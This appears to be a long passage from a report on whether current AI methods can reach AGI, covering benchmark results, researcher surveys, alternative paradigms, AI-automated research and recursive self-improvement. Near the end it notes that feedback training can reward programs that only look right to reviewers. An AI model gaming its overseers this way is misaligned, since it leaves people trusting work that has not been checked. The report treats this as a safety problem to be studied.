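Dreyfus was much less successful at predicting where progress would stop. He mocked the chess programs of the early 1960s, and in 1967 he lost to one written at MIT. He also thought computers would fail because they lacked the background understanding people get from having bodies and living in a society. Language models have learned much, though not all, of this from text. Neural networks have passed several points where critics expected them to stop, while people who enlarged expert systems ran into trouble quite quickly.

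Present methods could keep passing milestones without ever reaching human-level AI, just as a monkey trying to reach the moon could keep climbing higher in a tree. Somebody who understood gravity and the height of trees could predict that the monkey would fail. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so nobody can say how far present methods are from human-level AI or whether they lead there at all. Objections that identify a specific mechanism therefore deserve more attention than general doubts about whether progress will continue, and it matters that developers are finding ways around some of these mechanisms.

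### New tests and fast results

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure how well a system handles problems unlike those it has trained on. In ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn the controls and the goal, and they score better by using fewer actions. People can solve all the games. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, with the hardest in Tier 4.

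| Test | Best score around its release | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% (March 2025) | 77%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

The two FrontierMath figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4 in June 2026 with 43 problems instead of 50. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise from 5 to 97.6 percent. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

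The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, explains Astra's two same-day scores in "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (September 2026). The scores came from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which does not depend on the developer, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models.

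The 37-point gap seems to come largely from how Astra kept track of earlier events in a game. OpenAI closed it with ordinary engineering, which supports the view that refinement will be enough, but it also supports sceptics, because the engineering supplied something the model lacked. A planner mainly needs to know whether a complete system can do the work, and by that standard the 99.9 percent counts. It would be stronger evidence if the same software helped just as much in a real job that lasted for months. OpenAI says that Astra saturates the test, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

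A saturated test shows that a system can do those tasks under those conditions, which refutes anyone who said that present methods never would. It doesn't show that the system can do similar tasks outside the test, or do them reliably and cheaply. Developers may also have trained on the questions or on very similar ones, and Sarma and colleagues report such contamination in many widely used tests. Test designers also need questions with short answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on exactly these tasks. If present methods do poorly at slow, ambiguous work, most benchmarks won't reveal it.

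How much a saturated test should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that present methods are enough, and that if they are, a particular test has a 95 percent chance of falling within two years. If the planner thought the test had an 80 percent chance of falling anyway, its fall should raise the estimate from 50 to only 54 percent:

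0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

If the planner thought AI had only a 20 percent chance of beating the test without sufficient methods, the estimated probability that present methods are enough should rise to 83 percent. So AI's success on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against sceptics who expected the test to last for many years, but not necessarily against those who expected AI to beat every short, checkable test.

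When ARC-AGI-3 was released, every leading model scored under 1 percent on it, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77 percent on ARC-AGI-2 a month earlier. One might expect models approaching general ability to start higher on each new test, though the low scores were partly a result of the designers deliberately choosing tasks that were easy for people and hard for models. The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in under six months is at least as striking as the low start.

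### What AAAI asked 475 researchers

The best-known evidence that present methods are not enough is a survey that AAAI ran for its 2025 report, in which 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation, 19 percent worked in corporate research, and about 20 percent were students.

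News outlets reported the question in different ways. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as being about scaling up large language models, and TechSpot as being about adding computing power and data to current models. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted an account that stayed closer to AAAI's words. The difference matters because "current AI approaches" could mean at least three things:

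- the same kind of language model, made larger;
- neural networks in general, with the usual refinements;
- everything AI researchers now do, including logic-based methods.

Someone could think that the first of these is very unlikely to produce AGI and that the last is quite likely to. "Scaling up" is also narrower than the sufficiency assumption, which also covers refining and combining methods.

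Other answers suggest that many respondents had combinations in mind. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84 percent thought neural networks alone were not enough. In the section on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that symbolic techniques, which apply explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning needs. But symbolic AI is older than deep learning, so a system that joined the two could consist entirely of existing methods, as when a language model is used with Lean, unless joining them required a new idea. The computer scientist William Regli, quoted in Scientific American, calls such a combination a "two-headed beast", so a new idea may well be needed.

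The 76 percent may also represent fewer people than the headlines implied. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only about 55 percent answered on reasoning and 31 percent on robots. If as many answered on AGI as on reasoning, 76 percent would be about 200 people. Those who answered on AGI chose to do so, and they may not represent the respondents who skipped it. Answering "unlikely" also doesn't mean thinking it impossible, since a respondent who put the chance at 20 percent could reasonably have chosen that answer.

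Wording has large effects on such surveys. Sarma and colleagues cite a much larger survey, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Economic and legal delays could account for some of the 69-year gap, but probably not all of it.

AAAI's survey is also old for this field. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. According to The Decoder, the report described fundamental shortcomings in long-term planning, continual learning, human-like memory of events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. Models have since improved a great deal at planning, at least in software and games. For continual learning, they still rely mostly on notes and retraining. The survey is decent evidence that academic researchers in early 2025 did not expect larger language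 models alone to become AGI, but weak evidence of what they would think of the methods of late 2026.

### Who has changed their mind

Public statements by well-known researchers are weak evidence, since most of these researchers run or advise companies that depend on a particular answer. The statements do show what informed people believed at the time.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on January 5, 2025 that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (reported in Al-Sibai, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*). He later told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, but withdrew the remark a few days later. According to TechYes' *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi*, he said that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but not a big one. In March 2026 he told students that he bet there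 was another architecture to find that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer had improved on the LSTM.

Altman said in March that a better architecture probably exists, but he did not say that AGI has to wait for one. Marcus reads more into the remark, treating it as an admission that AGI needs more than scaling, and AI the News That's Fit to Prompt's *Sam Altman Concedes Scaling Alone Won't Reach AGI* (2026) repeated this reading. A viewer who summarised the whole talk understood Altman to mean that AGI was less than two years away and would help to find the architecture. A design that needed 350 times less compute would be very valuable even if the transformer could eventually do the same things. Still, Altman does seem to have become less confident between January 2025 and his interview with Forbes, because somebody who needs many medium-sized breakthroughs does not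 yet know everything about how to build AGI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been the most consistent optimist. Sarma and colleagues record that in October 2024 he said powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, helped by AI systems good enough at coding and research to build their successors. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. 2026 is almost over, but the later forecast extends to January 2028.

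Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has held a middle position. John D. Cook's blog quotes him as saying that half of the laboratory's effort goes into scaling and half into new ideas. In late 2025 he said that scaling might be enough for AGI, but that he suspected one or two more big breakthroughs would be needed. Marcus says that Hassabis is "no longer on board" with scaling. But Hassabis described much the same division of effort in an early 2024 interview, so he has probably changed his mind less than Marcus suggests.

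**Ilya Sutskever**, a co-founder of OpenAI, has changed his view the most. In 2023 he argued that predicting the next token well enough might take a model beyond human performance. By November 2025 he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that had ended, and he did not believe that making models a hundred times larger would transform their abilities. He thought that models generalised much worse than people, which is close to the objection about data efficiency. He and LeCun now lead companies pursuing other approaches.

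**Yann LeCun** has held since at least 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that language models lack an internal model of the world, contact with it through the senses, and the ability to plan. In October 2024 he expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. In September 2026 he was still calling language models "not a viable path" to it. His estimated date is closer to Amodei's than one might expect, because he thinks a different method could arrive fairly soon.

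Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, before ChatGPT, and has not changed his mind since. In 2025 he wrote in Fortune that he had always known scaling couldn't last. He was right that developers would need more than larger pretraining runs, but wrong if he meant that progress was about to stop. In September 2026 he disputed the claim that Astra was AGI, which is a much weaker position than saying that deep learning had hit a wall.

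Three of these people think AGI probably needs something new, and Hassabis leans the same way, but they don't agree on what. Cook's blog quotes John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders, as saying more modestly that "it's hard to know what we need."

### Observations that would separate the two sides

Both sides now expect models to saturate more benchmarks, so further saturation will not settle the question. A better test would use tasks that nobody had chosen with AI in mind. An independent group could draw several hundred tasks at random from the work people do in different jobs, including slow and poorly defined tasks, and record each year how new models do on their first attempt. If present methods are enough, failures should become rarer in every kind of work. If something is missing, failures should persist in a few kinds of work while everything else improves, and researchers could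 look there for what is missing.

Somebody could test whether a model can keep learning after training by giving it and several new employees the same job for a year. The model could keep notes, and its developer could retrain it by any existing method. Everyone improves in the first few weeks, so it would be more useful to compare their progress between the sixth month and the twelfth, when the employees are still getting better at things they couldn't write down. If the model improved as much as they did over those months, that would remove what may be the strongest objection to the view that present methods are enough.

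Hassabis has suggested a test of whether models can go beyond human concepts. A developer would train a model only on material from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be very strong evidence that present methods are enough, but failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model needs, so the model might have failed for lack of data.

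Developers could also settle the narrower dispute about size by training one model with ten or a hundred times the compute of another and changing nothing else. This would be expensive, and a company that had found better methods would have little reason to leave them out. OpenAI and its competitors have probably learned something about this from their own training runs, but they rarely publish enough for outsiders to know what.

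Both sides would first have to write down their definitions, or they will end up arguing about whether Altman's medium-sized breakthroughs were refinements or discoveries. Planners who believe in present methods could list the techniques they now rely on, and sceptics could say which abilities they expect to be missing in 2028 even if compute keeps growing at its current rate. Without those commitments, sceptics can always point to another unsolved task and optimists can always ask for another tenfold increase in compute.

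## Plans that depend on a discovery, made by people or by AI

Planners who think present methods will fall short have to fund the search for a discovery without knowing when it will come. They can still decide how many approaches to fund, what to test first and when to give up. Several new companies are backing researchers who have their own ideas about what is missing. OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to use present methods to build AI systems that do AI research, hoping these systems will find whatever is missing.

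### Planning without a date

Suppose a funder can back ten approaches, each with a 10 percent chance of working. If the chances are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one works, and with twenty approaches it is 88 percent. But researchers in one field often share assumptions. Suppose all the approaches rely on an idea that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each has a 20 percent chance of working if it is true and none if it isn't. Each approach still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 45 percent with ten approaches and only 49 percent with twenty. To get above 50 percent, the funder has to find an approach that doesn't need the shared idea.

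Small early tests make it affordable to look at many ideas. Suppose that one of twenty ideas works and that developing each costs 20, so developing them all costs 400. Suppose also that a test costs 1 per idea, and that the good idea passes 80 percent of the time and each bad one 10 percent of the time. If the funder develops only the ideas that pass, an average of 2.7, the total cost falls to about 74, but there is a one in five chance of discarding the only idea that works. The risk is greater for ideas that work only at a large scale, as reinforcement learning on language models did.

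Knowing when to stop is harder. Suppose a funder thinks an approach has a 30 percent chance of being sound, and that a sound approach would have a 50 percent chance of producing a convincing result each year. The chance that the approach is sound falls to 18 percent after one year without a result, just under 10 percent after two, and 5 percent after three. If the funder had decided at the start to stop below 10 percent, it would stop after the second year. But if a sound approach had only a 10 percent chance of producing a result each year, two years without one would lower the estimate only to 26 percent. In that case the funder needs intermediate results that a sound approach would produce and an unsound one probably wouldn't.

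Writing these down in advance would have partly answered Cooper's complaint at DARPA that nobody could tell a slow success in open-ended research from a failure. It wouldn't have prevented every mistake. DARPA gave up on speech recognition in 1976, shortly before researchers made it work, so there is a case for keeping a few people on an idea after the main funding ends.

### World models

Many sceptics complain that current AI systems need too much experience. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares Waymo's driverless cars with a learner driver in Florida, who needs 50 supervised hours to get a licence. Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the learner would drive about 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has had more than 130,000 times as much practice on real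 roads. The comparison is a little unfair, because the learner has already spent about sixteen years watching how things move.

Yann LeCun wants to give machines that kind of background knowledge through a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. His design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A network that predicts every pixel of a video wastes capacity on unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves. JEPA instead turns each part of the video into a shorter list of numbers, then learns to predict the numbers for a missing part from the numbers for the rest. These numbers can leave out the movement of the leaves and still track a passing car. However, the network could learn to give everything the same numbers, which would make its predictions correct but useless, so designers have to add training rules that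 prevent this.

A robot can use such a model to plan by predicting the results of several possible movements and making the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Meta trained its V-JEPA 2 model on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm using the model in new surroundings picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. This supports LeCun's view that watching first can reduce the practice a machine needs. But Transformer notes that this kind of planning has worked only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun hopes that the same approach will eventually handle abstract goals, such as launching a product in a new market.

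LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026. Other companies, including Google DeepMind, also build what they call world models, and some of these already help train self-driving cars. Many of these models generate images in full detail, the method LeCun rejects, so their success wouldn't show that JEPA is the right approach.

### Learning from experience

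David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, thinks machines should learn mainly by acting and seeing what happens. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised about $1 billion in 2026. His best evidence is AlphaZero, a 2017 program that started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and overtook the strongest existing chess program after a few hours on thousands of processors.

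Learning from trial and error is slow if the only feedback is a win or a loss at the end. Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out in the 1980s, also learns from changes in the program's own expectations:

V(before) ← V(before) + α[V(after) − V(before)]

V is the estimated chance of winning from a position, and α sets how far to adjust it. If a program estimates its chances at 50 percent and the estimate rises to 60 after its next move, the first estimate was probably too low. With α at 0.1, the program raises that first estimate to 51 percent without waiting for the game to end. The brain's dopamine system turned out to use much the same procedure.

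In chess, AlphaZero had a perfect simulator and clear rules for who won. Silver's company needs substitutes for both in science, business or ordinary life, where experiments take time and people disagree about what counts as success. Its systems also have to start learning without the advantage that language models got from pretraining on human text.

Sutton's own programme is the Alberta Plan, which he published in 2022 with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, his colleagues at the University of Alberta. It sets out twelve steps, from making simple predictions continually to building agents that plan with a model of their world. The agent never stops learning, so there is no training stage after which its parameters stay fixed. The Alberta Plan is a university programme with a far smaller budget than the new companies have.

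One result from Sutton's group shows why the early steps matter. In 2024 the group reported training ordinary networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th. Besides forgetting old tasks, the networks had become worse at learning new ones. The group largely prevented this decline by continually resetting a small number of little-used units. Because this is a modest repair to an existing method, it may support the view that continual learning needs only refinement. Nobody has shown that it would let a large language model learn a job over several months.

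### Logic, secrecy and an even split

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with programs that apply explicit rules. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, used a symbolic program to deduce everything that followed from a geometry problem. If that didn't produce a proof, a language model added a new point or line to the diagram, and the symbolic program ran again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from mathematical olympiads, compared with 10 for the best earlier program.

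This was a success for the combination, but in July 2025 language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's olympiad in ordinary mathematical prose, with no symbolic engine. Symbolic tools such as Lean are still very useful for checking proofs. But the idea that a system needs symbols built into its reasoning has lost some support, at least in mathematics, where one would expect symbols to help most.

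Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion in 2024 and a reported $2 billion the next year at a valuation of $32 billion. It has no product and has not disclosed its method. Sutskever describes the present as an age of research "again, just with big computers", so he still sees a role for scale. Outsiders cannot apply any of the tests or stopping rules above to his company, and it is unclear whether his investors can.

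Google DeepMind is large enough to pursue both scaling and innovation. Demis Hassabis describes its effort as evenly split between the two and is betting that "you're going to need both to get to AGI", as John D. Cook's blog quotes him. He didn't say whether he was counting people, money or computing time, and the split could be very different for each. A hundred researchers working on new designs might use less compute than one large training run. "Innovation" may cover refinements of existing methods as well as attempts at something new.

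A report from Hassabis's laboratory illustrates how the two halves could overlap. Genewein and colleagues list scaling, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating agents and AI that improves itself as routes from AGI to more capable AI, and say developers may follow several at once. They also attribute past efficiency gains mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. That conflicts with the MIT estimate that the transformer alone accounted for 72 percent of the gain. If Genewein and colleagues are right, a laboratory could spend the innovation half of its effort on small changes and do very well.

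### How long until another transformer?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made the Lindy's Law estimate mentioned earlier in the discussion of reusing data centres. He gave a median wait of nine years for another method as important as the transformer, and a 25 percent chance that one would arrive within three years.

The figures follow from a single assumption, which is that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last discovery and the next. If T years have passed and the remaining wait is w, the fraction of the gap already behind us is T/(T + w), and that fraction is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than t years whenever the fraction is less than T/(T + t), so:

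P(wait longer than t) = T/(T + t)

With T = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or 50 percent. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75 percent, so the chance of a discovery within three years is 25 percent.

The same formula results if discoveries arrive at random at a steady rate and the planner has no idea what the rate is. If the planner knew that the average gap was nine years, the median wait would be 6.2 years, with a 25 percent chance of a discovery within 2.6 years. The short-term estimate would hardly change, but the chance of waiting more than 27 years would fall from 25 percent to 5 percent.

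A lot depends on which past event counts as comparable. The table applies the formula in 2026 to four dates from Alexander's own list.

| Last comparable discovery | Years since | 25 percent chance within | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

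Alexander chose the second row because LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models and transformers. He argues that AGI will probably still use deep learning, so he doesn't think anyone has to go back as far as the last row. Someone who thinks AGI needs something as different from deep learning as deep learning was from the simple networks of 1967 should expect a much longer wait.

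We also can't use the formula to work out where in a gap we are. Its median is too short during the first half of any gap and too long during the second. In 1970, three years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a median wait of three years for the next discovery of that rank, but the real wait was forty. In 2009 it would have given a median of 42 years, and the discovery arrived the following year.

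Alexander's other main assumption is that two trends roughly cancel out. Easy discoveries come first, so later ones should take longer, but the number of researchers keeps growing. He expects the growth to have the larger effect and calls his estimate an upper bound on the wait. If research effort had grown 20 percent a year since 2017 and continued to do so, counting effort instead of years would reduce the median wait from nine years to about three. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate. Nobody has measured which trend is stronger for discoveries as rare as the transformer.

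The next important method may also exist already. Few people in 2017 foresaw how important the transformer would become, and a paper from 2023 or 2024 might look just as important by 2030. Alexander thinks that if scaling stopped working, laboratories would spend a few months trying ideas they already had and then carry on. This is possible, but it assumes that one of those ideas works, and having plenty of ideas was not enough for Lenat's team or the builders of expert systems.

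So the estimate is useful mainly for answering people who are certain that a new paradigm is decades away. A 25 percent chance within three years is a fair starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the field, but it would be unwise to base a budget on it.

### Building the researcher first

OpenAI plans to speed up the search by automating it. In October 2025, Sam Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first deadline and was making strong progress toward the second.

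OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research jobs, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. The definition allows for plenty of human help, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

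Researchers now hand over more work to agents. By mid-August the research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. As eWeek points out, this doesn't mean that agents could replace three researchers for each one employed. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

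To measure AI's part in its work, Anthropic's staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 kinds at its most specific level, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude, the company's own model, investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part in it from AL0, no AI, to AL5, full autonomy. Raj explains the important levels in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

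Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, and did no work at AL5. Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude's own role, which is an obvious weakness, but it compared the ratings with those of its staff. Globaia reports that Claude and staff gave the same rating 59 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 97 percent of the time, while two staff members rating the same task gave the same rating only 35 percent of the time. Claude's ratings therefore seem about as good as the staff's. However, they measure who does the work, and a laboratory could automate a quarter of its tasks without making any discovery sooner.

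It also matters which tasks AI does. Epoch AI made a rough map of 62 tasks at the leading laboratories. According to Globaia's description of the map, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data and launching runs, but it only helps people think when they choose what to work on and allocate compute.

### Two papers and their first authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), most of them outside the AI companies, tested the missing part directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model differ from the data it learned on. The agent had six days, $3,000 of access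 to the model and separate money for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers.

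The agents went wrong in choosing what to do next. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. Such tests would often miss a working idea, but the agents treated them as reliable. Neither agent fundamentally changed course after the first ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

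AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same faults that the human experts found. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviewers to train better AI researchers, because recognising poor work seems to be easier for models than producing good work. But both papers were poor, so the reviewers may be ones that would reject any paper.

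Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. The researchers also don't know how much of AI development depends on open questions like these. If laboratories can make most of their progress by improving measurable scores, agents that are good at engineering may be enough for a long time.

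### Whether the loop sustains itself

Supporters of the plan expect each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, calculated how strong that effect must be. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. In their basic model this happens if:

ε₁ + ε₂ × ε₃ > 1

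Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. ε₁ is the effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement, and it is low if ideas get harder to find. ε₂ is the effect of better algorithms on what AI can do, and ε₃ is the effect of more capable AI on the rate of improvement. With invented values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.8 and progress slows down. If ε₃ rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and progress speeds up. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because even in a fully automated laboratory, ideas could get harder to find faster than the AI improves.

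They roughly estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The actual figure since coding agents appeared was about 9 percent, though it was rising. Because these gains compound, the gap widens with each point. Over a 15-point rise, gains of 9 percent a point would make research 3.6 times as productive, while gains of 15 percent would make it about 8 times as productive.

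Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In his October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he cites OpenAI figures in which researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. At that rate, ten times the tokens would yield roughly 25 percent more experiments. This is a good reason not to measure progress by token counts. But the number of experiments is a poor measure too, because agents may have made each experiment better and the supply of chips may have limited how many researchers could run.

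Naam also doubts that huge numbers of agents will help with the hardest problems. If one agent has a 1 percent chance of finding an idea, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 percent chance. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, and if none of them can find the idea, making more attempts won't help. He leaves open whether groups of agents can produce conceptual breakthroughs. The introduction to his post mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents. However, mathematicians had already stated that problem.

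Newer evidence favours the optimists. METR spent about eleven weeks from August to October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). According to Globaia, METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, with the share reaching about 80 percent by October 2026. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

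This doesn't contradict the September calculation, and two of METR's investigators had worked on both. Progress can speed up while compute and staff are growing, even if it couldn't keep accelerating on its own. METR's data fit a single jump in pace as well as they fit a loop, and including models from other companies lowers the speed-up to 1.4 times. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that it did so because the evidence might show competitors how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but thinks it is hard to say how much.

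The staff's own impressions are inconclusive. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the models were improving only about twice as fast. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

### What the plan still takes for granted

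According to Globaia's summary of METR's account, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". This kind of help requires only a weak sufficiency assumption, that present methods can produce good research engineers, and they probably already have.

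Help with engineering can speed up research only so much, though. Suppose engineering takes 80 percent of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, while deciding what to try takes as long as before. The project then takes 28 percent of the original time, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time at all, research would go only five times as fast. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and hold back progress. Large experiments also take time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) shows that truly runaway growth requires the time for each trip around the loop to shrink rapidly toward zero, and concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

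The stronger version of the plan, in which AI makes the missing discovery, assumes that present methods are enough to build an AI researcher that can make it. Whether building that researcher is easier than building AGI depends on what present systems lack. If they lack only physical skill, an AI researcher with no body could still find a better way to train robots. But if they can't learn from months of experience, or form concepts that aren't in human writing, the researcher probably can't either, and it would need that ability to make the discovery.

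Human researchers with good AI engineers might still get past that obstacle, as people have done before with worse tools. A company that counts on this needs to keep people who have their own ideas about what is missing, and enough spare compute to test those ideas. If it instead relies on automated researchers and finds in 2028 that they still can't choose a promising direction, it will have to start looking then, and Alexander's formula will give a median wait of eleven years from that point.

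## Safety plans that assume present methods

People who work on AI safety also have to guess which methods will lead to AGI, because they need to know what kind of system they are trying to make safe. Much of their research assumes that developers will build AGI by scaling up and refining present methods. Even if developers do, present safety methods may not work on AGI, although it is easy to assume that they will.

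Training on human feedback, for example, works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a program that nobody can fully check, the same training rewards programs that look right to the reviewer, whether or not they are. Developers could build such a model with existing methods, as a transformer trained in the usual stages, but they might still need a new discovery for *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to try to do what people want.

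### Christiano's case for preparing early

When Christiano described prosaic AGI in 2016, he wanted alignment researchers to make it their largest focus. He thought there was a reasonable chance, over 10 percent, that people would build it. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as it was if AI arrived later. If early arrival has a 10 percent chance, this weighting gives the early case 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 and the later case 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the early case deserves slightly more than half of the effort.

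He argued that this work could start immediately because most of the missing details, such as the design of the network, would hardly affect it. Even if each possible design needed a completely different safety method, researchers could work on the most likely one. If that design had a 25 percent chance of being right, knowing the right design in advance would make their work at most four times as valuable.

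Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align a prosaic AGI. Christiano replied that this claim is very hard to support because it covers every solution anyone might think of. He added that if it was true, people needed to know soon, because they would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe instead of hoping to catch up on alignment later.

None of this assumes that the safety methods of 2016 were good enough, and Christiano said they weren't. Reinforcement learning could train a system to pursue any score a computer could easily calculate, but nobody knew how to make it pursue what people wanted, and the proposals for doing so were too vague to turn into code. His argument for starting early has held up well. He helped develop training on human feedback before anyone had built a large language model, and developers later used it on nearly all such models.

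### Google DeepMind's assumption

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that the "current paradigm" will remain the main way of making AI more capable, which means using more and more compute and data, turning them into abilities through learning and search, and improving the algorithms that do this. They want safety methods that a developer could add to its existing training process at short notice, because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030.

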